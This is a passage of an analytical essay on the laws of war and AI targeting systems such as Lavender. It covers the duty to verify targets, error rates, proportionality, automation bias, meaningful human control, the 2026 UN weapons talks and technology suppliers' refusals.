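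Hardly anyone proposes a percentage. Geoffrey Corn, another scholar whom Schmitt and Schauss discuss, comes close by borrowing graded standards from American search-and-seizure law, but these are still expressed in words, from "reasonable suspicion" up to a standard like "clear and convincing" proof. Most lawyers avoid numbers because the acceptable risk depends on the target, the urgency and the harm a mistake would cause. Publishing a figure could also discourage improvement, because officers told that a 10 percent error rate is acceptable have less reason to look for errors they could remove.

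### How American doctrine changed

Haque argued mainly against the US Defense Department, which denied in its 2015 Law of War Manual that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. In *Misdirected*, Haque (2017) called the department's position on doubt "unreasonable and dangerous". Schmitt and Schauss also thought the department had misread customary law.

The department reversed itself in July 2023. In Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, the department's general counsel, Caroline Krass, described a "legal duty to presume" that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The revised manual also has a new section on verification, with examples such as checking how reliable the intelligence is and confirming that the person about to be attacked is the intended target. Critics questioned whether customary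 international law required the change, and Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) called the presumption a "misnomer". Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, considered the revisions significant but confusing to implement.

The new text requires less than Haque's minimum. According to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), commanders need an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is military and may attack "even if they have some doubt". There is no "fixed standard of evidence or proof", but speculation is not enough. Under the manual, being a male of military age is also not enough on its own. An American officer who made only the check Abraham's sources described, confirming that a marked person was a man, would have to rely on the software's rating for everything else.

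Sari's 2026 paper still cites the July 2023 edition, but the department has cut much of the staff who helped commanders protect civilians. Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the department had also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. A month later, Rose and Allam (2026) reported in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that the backlash might lead to a partial restoration.

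### Where errors enter, and what an attacker can do about them

The duty to verify covers more than an officer's final check of a name. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) divides targeting into stages and argues that attackers must take feasible precautions at each one. He considers a precaution feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military drawbacks, such as delay, extra staff or missed militants. He illustrates his argument with reports about Lavender and "Where's Daddy?", without assuming that they are accurate.

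Targeting begins with legal qualification, when an army decides which classes of people it may attack. If it wrongly includes police officers, even perfect software will put civilians on the target list. Wolf sees no sign that Lavender played a substantial part at this stage, so the relevant precaution is the usual legal review.

The army then chooses a method of classifying people. If analysts working without software make fewer mistakes, using them is a possible precaution, although they will produce fewer targets. Wolf stresses that software is not necessarily less accurate.

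The army must next choose which features the software looks for. Software like Lavender relies on proxies, such as membership of a WhatsApp group, that do not themselves make anyone a lawful target. A uniform is also a proxy, but a much better one when only soldiers wear it. Weak proxies can be informative in combination, and the army must decide how many of them put a person on the list. In Wolf's hypothetical example, 99 percent of people with every feature are militants, but only half of all militants have every feature. Requiring fewer features would identify more militants but also put more civilians on the list. Wolf regards measuring the error rate as the first precaution, because nobody can judge the value of the other precautions without it.

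At the classification stage, the software applies those features and an officer accepts or rejects the result. The officer can judge whether the result looks plausible or apply a test that the software has not used. Wolf treats the reported check that the target is male as a test of the second kind. Its value depends on how many mistakes it catches.

Finally, the army must identify and locate the person. As a precaution, it might use a second source to confirm who is carrying a phone or whether the person is at home. An error at this stage can lead the army to hit the wrong target even if it took care in the earlier steps. During the Kosovo war, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it had mistaken the embassy for another building.

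According to the officers, the army measured Lavender's error rate and then used the result as a reason to drop further checks. Wolf's analysis supports the opposite conclusion, because a higher error rate makes each additional check more valuable. If 20 percent of flagged targets are wrong, halving that share removes ten wrong targets from every hundred flagged. Halving a 10 percent share removes five from every hundred, and halving a 1 percent share removes one from every two hundred.

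Whether the army could have done more to check its targets depends on how many analysts and how much time it had. Suppose a proper review took an analyst one hour and the army planned to strike 5,000 junior militants. A hundred analysts working ten hours a day could review them all in five days. The army might answer that those analysts had more urgent work, or that the men would have joined the fighting in the meantime. Outsiders cannot assess either claim without the army's records. But the army would find it harder to show that it couldn't wait if a man was at home with his family than if he was about to fire.

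### Can an average settle the doubt about one man?

Sari's paper concerns autonomous weapons, but the verification rule he analyses is the same for decision-support systems. He argues that an attacker must verify the actual person or object under attack. An army that knows rocket launchers are military objectives must still establish that the vehicle on its sensor is a launcher and not a lorry. Verification therefore involves gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status and confirming that the person about to be struck is the one the evidence concerns.

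The duty also continues until the attack. Sari notes that under the Danish and Norwegian military manuals, putting someone on an approved target list does not fulfil it. Checking a sample of several hundred names can help an army judge how reliable a list is, but not whether a particular man still has his old phone or is inside the house.

The best argument for relying on an average is that all evidence about identity is probabilistic. A soldier who recognises a uniform depends on the fact that people wearing it are usually soldiers. If 90 percent of the people with a certain rating are militants, the rating is evidence about each of them, and it may be better than a tired analyst's impression. A law that permits attacks despite some doubt cannot exclude evidence merely because it is statistical.

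The opposing argument is that an attacker who relies on an average ignores differences he could discover. Imagine that nine militants and a cook leave a building one at a time. A sniper who fires at the first man out has a 90 percent chance of hitting a militant, but he knows nothing that distinguishes that man from the cook. If he could wait a moment to see who is carrying a weapon, the 90 percent chance would be a weak justification for firing without looking. The appeals judges in the Yugoslavia tribunal's case against Dragomir Milošević took a similar view of places. They required attacks to be assessed case by case rather than by the general character of the zones in which they occurred.

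The second argument is stronger when officers can get more information. A system's average accuracy can justify suspicion, and may justify an attack if no further check is feasible, but it cannot excuse officers from reading the file when they can. According to Abraham's sources, the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence behind a marking. If that is true, the reported accuracy of 90 percent does not show that the army met its duty to verify.

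### The other people in the house

A strike can be unlawful even if the target is correctly identified. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Abraham's sources said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant and, on several occasions, authorised more than 100 for a single commander. The military denies that it approves strikes by category.

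Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, criticises fixed allowances of this kind. The United States and some of its allies have used a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a number of expected civilian deaths below which officers may approve a strike without higher approval. Dorsey argues that such a number reduces a judgement about a particular attack to arithmetic, and that commanders may anchor on it even when new information no longer supports it. She expects AI to make this worse by producing estimates faster than people can question them.

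A cutoff is legitimate if it only determines who must approve a strike. An officer considering a strike below the cutoff must still judge whether killing that particular militant is worth the number of civilian lives at risk. Dorsey's criticism is strongest when the cutoff replaces that judgment, as one of Abraham's sources described: "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist."

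A calculation shows how much these allowances matter compared with the error rate. Suppose an army bombs 100 homes, killing everyone inside. Each home contains one marked man and the same number of other people, all civilians.

| Wrong-flag share | Others in each home | Militants killed | Civilians killed | Strikes that kill no militant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 | 90 | 1,010 | 10 |
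| 1 percent | 10 | 99 | 1,001 | 1 |
| 10 percent | 5 | 90 | 510 | 10 |

Cutting the error rate from 10 percent to 1 percent saves only nine civilians out of 1,010, while halving the number of bystanders saves 500, because nearly all of them are bystanders. More accurate software would therefore save few civilians if the army continued to bomb occupied homes. Wolf notes that striking men at home, as the officers described, appears to maximise the harm to bystanders. Attackers have a separate duty to choose means and methods that minimise such harm, for example by waiting until the man is away from home.

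The error rate still matters greatly for the strikes that hit the wrong man. In the first row, ten mistaken strikes kill 110 civilians and no militants. At 1 percent, one mistaken strike kills 11 civilians. Those deaths bring no military advantage, whereas a commander could weigh the deaths in the other strikes against an advantage. A commander who knows the error rate should also discount the expected advantage of every strike before deciding whether the bystanders' deaths would be excessive.

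### When a mistake becomes unlawful or criminal

Courts judge a mistaken attack by what the attacker could have known beforehand. In the case of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, the appeals judges asked whether an attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that an object was contributing to military action. The same approach would excuse an officer who had consistent evidence from several sources and no time for another check, even if the man killed turned out to be a militant's cousin with the same name. It would not excuse a force that skipped a check it could easily have made. An honest belief can still be unreasonable, and a state can breach its duty to verify targets without anyone intending to harm civilians.

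Criminal liability requires more. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, it is a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. A mistake of fact is a defence if it means that the accused lacked this intent, so an officer who made an honest but careless mistake may escape conviction. The Yugoslavia tribunal, however, held in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić that recklessness was enough for the crime of wilfully attacking civilians. A commander who knowingly disregarded a serious risk of misidentification would be more likely to be convicted under that standard.

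A known error rate makes it hard for such a commander to claim surprise. If 10 percent of targets are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that 44 strikes in a row all hit militants is below 1 percent. Anyone who authorises thousands of strikes from the list knows that some will be aimed at civilians. That knowledge alone does not prove a crime, because commanders in any long war can predict that their forces will make mistakes. The case for a crime is much stronger if the commander also knew of a feasible check that would have prevented many of the mistakes and told officers to skip it. Wolf adds that an extremely high error rate that officers do not correct may make the method indiscriminate and therefore unlawful, though he does not say how high.

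If the officers' account is right, the people who knew the test result and set the policy would bear the most responsibility. An officer who was given a name and told to treat it as an order knew less and had less freedom to investigate. But an officer who had a specific reason to doubt that a particular man belonged on the list, and went ahead because the list was "statistically" fine, would find it harder to call the death a reasonable mistake.

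## Whether human review can make an imperfect system acceptable

Defenders of decision-support systems often respond to worries about errors by pointing to the person who approves each target. They argue that even if 10 percent of the targets on a list are wrong, the errors harm nobody if a competent officer removes them before anyone fires. The Israeli military relies on this argument when it says that an analyst independently verifies every target. The argument's strength depends on how many mistakes reviewers actually remove.

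Suppose a system marks 1,000 men as militants and 100 of them are not. A reviewer who catches half of those errors cuts the number of attacks aimed at the wrong man from 100 to 50. By the officers' account, the 20-second check confirmed only that each target was male, which would catch none of the errors.

The number of names a reviewer rejects is a poor measure of the quality of the review. If 10 percent of a list of 1,000 names were wrong, someone who rejected half the names at random would cut the list to 500, but about 50 of those, still 10 percent, would be wrong. To know what its reviewers contribute, an army must measure how many wrong flags they catch and how many real militants they reject. Airport security services run a similar test by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. An army could likewise slip the files of known civilians into its reviewers' queue.

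### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs evidence the software did not use. If a phone registration is out of date, an officer who rereads the same phone data will probably repeat the mistake, while a recent recording of the user's voice might expose it. The officer also needs enough time to look at that evidence and enough training to know which mistakes the system tends to make. He must also be free to reject a target. An officer whose superiors shout for more targets, as B. described, faces their anger if he rejects a name but not if he approves it.

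Even a reviewer with time and evidence may defer to the machine. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* defines automation bias as a tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other available information calls it into question, and says that stress makes the bias worse.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested how unreliable AI advice affects decisions about whether to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw a rapid series of images, each with a symbol that marked the target as friend or enemy. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which it was. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, participants usually changed their answers,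 and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing.

The participants were not trained analysts and could rely only on a fading memory, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how many of Lavender's errors an intelligence officer would catch. It does show that people may abandon a correct judgement about killing because a machine disagrees, even when they have been given no reason to trust it.

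Training helps, but a short introductory course could leave officers more trusting of AI than they were before it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

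These results fit what the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven had already argued in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), that having a person in the process does not amount to control. In their account, the whole system must respond to the moral reasons that ought to govern the decision, and the outcome must be traceable to someone who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. Approval by an officer who does not know why a name was selected does not meet the second condition. Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz are more pessimistic. They argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) that systematic killing teaches the people involved to see human beings as items to process, which weakens the restraint that review is supposed to provide. If they are right, better procedures would solve only part of the problem.

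### What the rival standards would require

Campaigners want the law to require meaningful human control, which means that people must understand, judge and be able to stop each use of force. The British organisation Article 36, which popularised the phrase, applies it beyond autonomous weapons. Its *Comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) argue that states should permit no weapon "or practice in the use of force" without such control, and support treating weapons that need only "nominal human input" as autonomous. For a Lavender-type system, the standard would require an officer to know why the software marked a man, weigh the evidence about him and be able to stop the attack. A 20-second check of his sex would not meet the standard, but a careful review would, even if it missed some mistakes, because the standard sets no error rate.

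The US Defense Department uses a looser phrase in Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, which requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive lets the appropriate level vary with the weapon and the circumstances. Its testing rules are more concrete, though it sets no maximum failure rate. Developers must show in realistic trials that a weapon works as expected against adversaries who take countermeasures, and that it is robust enough to keep failures rare and limit their consequences.

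It also governs only autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so a database that proposes names falls outside it. But if an army applied its testing rules to Lavender by analogy, a single sample of several hundred names would hardly be enough, because testers would have to try the system on people who swap phones and test it again when the army changed how it worked.

The third phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", comes from a UN body, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The group's *Rolling text* (2025) explains some of what the phrase requires. A human must assess the legal obligations, and those responsible must be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. States should also test systems in realistic simulations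 and take measures against automation bias.

But the text covers only weapons that identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". A Lavender-type system has a human operator, at least formally. The December 2025 text also no longer includes the sentence about nominal input that Article 36 had welcomed, so an army could escape the rules by adding a person who approves every target. If the same measures applied to decision-support systems, the limit on the number of engagements would matter most, because it would stop an army from marking people as targets faster than its officers could assess them.

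### How the UN talks ended

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. The group's chair circulated another version of the text on 5 June 2026 and a draft final report in July, according to the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft still required human judgement and control, with specific measures to achieve them, and called for weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

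Most of those qualities were removed on the last day, 4 September, when the group adopted its report. The final version drops predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the two countries had also forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. The group's report still affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, now in the order "control and human judgment".

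States already disagree about what those words require. In a United Nations transcript of the session, Türkiye said for the record that they create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of control, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria called for negotiations on a protocol that would separate "the acceptable and the unacceptable". Britain and China both welcomed the report and asked for a new mandate that all members could accept, without calling for a ban.

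Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the November review conference began with majority support for negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". On 21 November the members settled for a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal force undecided. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) lists Israel, Russia and the United States as opponents of a binding treaty.

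American policy is changing too. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, but it had published no new version by late September, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Post's report. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command must begin operating by 1 October 2027. It is meant to build and field unmanned systems quickly and at scale. If the revised directive weakens the testing rules, it will do so while the number of weapons they cover is growing.

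### Objections to the error rate and objections to delegation

In its submission, the ICRC accepts that well-designed decision-support systems, used properly, "may help to avoid or reduce civilian harm", for instance by detecting civilians near a target. But it says people must make the legal judgements, including whether a target is a military objective. It calls an officer who attacks solely on the software's output a "human rubber stamp". The officer should assess all the information reasonably available, including the output. The ICRC names no error rate that would excuse the officer from doing so.

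It is stricter about autonomous weapons and wants a treaty to ban any that target people. In its August working paper, the organisation argues mainly from risk, saying it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant danger of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering fighters. It also considers these weapons ethically unacceptable.

*The machines must not choose who dies* (Owuamanam, 2026), an article on the ICRC's blog that month, goes further, though it does not represent the organisation's position. Eberechukwu Owuamanam, a Jesuit humanitarian worker, argues that talk of "thresholds" and "acceptable risk" can hide what people are deciding. He objects that nobody has the death on their conscience at the moment an autonomous weapon kills. A lower error rate would not answer that objection. His argument concerns autonomous weapons,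 so it applies to Lavender only to the extent that the approving officer had stopped making a decision.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has made a similar objection to both kinds of system. He calls the autonomous targeting of people a moral line that states must not cross. In April 2024, responding to the reports about AI targeting in Gaza, he said no part of a life-and-death decision affecting whole families should fall to "the cold calculation of algorithms". Taken literally, this would bar an officer from weighing even a well-tested algorithm's rating along with other evidence, which the ICRC would allow.

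A group of UN special rapporteurs, independent experts who report to the Human Rights Council, took a different position the same month. They said that if the reports were true, the use of the systems together with "lowered human due diligence" helped to explain the scale of death and destruction in Gaza. Better checking would partly address that complaint.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition whose members include Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, objects to delegation at any error rate. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) says that real accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch has also criticised Lavender's ratings as unreliable. Its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) asks for a ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, whichever term the treaty uses.

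The two objections can lead to opposite verdicts. If officers approve a list without reading it, but the list is 99.9 percent accurate, someone worried about wrongful deaths might accept the system, while someone worried about delegation would not. If 10 percent of the list is wrong, but officers study every file and reject most of the errors, the opponent of delegation has less to object to, though the remaining errors still lead to wrongful deaths. Both objections apply to Lavender as the officers describe it, which is one reason its critics can all oppose the system without agreeing on what would fix it.

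### The dispute over speed

An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name can approve 1,000 targets in under six hours. A proper review takes far longer. An army that uses software to produce targets faster has to add reviewers in proportion, review each target less thoroughly, or let targets wait.

The US military used a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic to identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran, which began in February 2026, according to InternetUA, citing the Post. Ynetnews' *The first AI war?* cites a Times of London report that 20 soldiers now did intelligence work that had taken 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. If those 20 people had divided the 1,000 targets among themselves and each worked a 12-hour shift, they would have had about 14 minutes per target. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different reports and may describe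 different work, and commanders and lawyers would have added their own time. Fourteen minutes is far longer than 20 seconds, but it is short for establishing what a building is used for.

On the first day of that war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them children under 12 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016.

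The weapon, the death toll and the site's history are on record. Whether AI helped choose the school has not been established, and the military's use of AI elsewhere that day does not prove that software proposed this target. The site's history shows why independent evidence matters, whether a person or a program put the building on the list. If the attackers relied on information from before the wall went up, a reviewer who reread the file would have found it consistent but could have noticed a separate building in a recent image.

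Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Supporters of the technology can reply that software sorts data for analysts, leaving them more time to check. The ICRC agrees that faster and fuller analysis can help an army obey the law. But a commander can use the time saved for more targets instead, and by the officers' account the Israeli army did.

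### Suppliers as an outside check

Companies that provide the software or computing power are outside the chain of command and can refuse to take part, as Google did in 2018. Thousands of its employees signed a letter against its work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme whose record in Somalia remains disputed. They objected to joining "the business of war", however accurate the software was. In June the company said it would not renew the contract, and it also promised not to design AI for weapons. General Joseph Dunford, then the most senior US officer, criticised technology companies that sought business in China but would not work with the American military. The Pentagon continued the programme with other suppliers, including Palantir, and Google dropped its promise on weapons in February 2025.

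Microsoft acted on narrower grounds in September 2025, when it blocked Unit 8200 from some of its cloud services after protests by its workers and press reports about its Israeli contracts. It had found that the unit was using those services to store and process data from the mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft made no finding about targeting errors, although the officers said Lavender's ratings drew on surveillance data. An Israeli security official told reporters that the block did not damage the military's operational capabilities.

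Workers at Google and Amazon have protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Google replied that the contract did not cover sensitive military work relevant to weapons or intelligence, and it dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins in April 2024. According to Ynetnews, Israel wrote clauses into the contracts to stop either company from ending its services under political pressure. Israeli officials also see openly available AI models as a way around suppliers' restrictions, because the military can run them on its own servers.

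Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of civilians. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said today's AI systems "simply are not reliable enough" to operate such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and said the two restricted uses involved many grey areas. When negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a national security risk, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. Anthropic's competitor OpenAI then said the Pentagon had accepted similar conditions from it.

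Anthropic's restriction did not cover decision support. Ynetnews reported that Claude still played a central part in planning the strikes on Iran that week, after Trump's order. So Claude was helping to choose targets for people to approve, although Anthropic considered it too unreliable to fire without a person.
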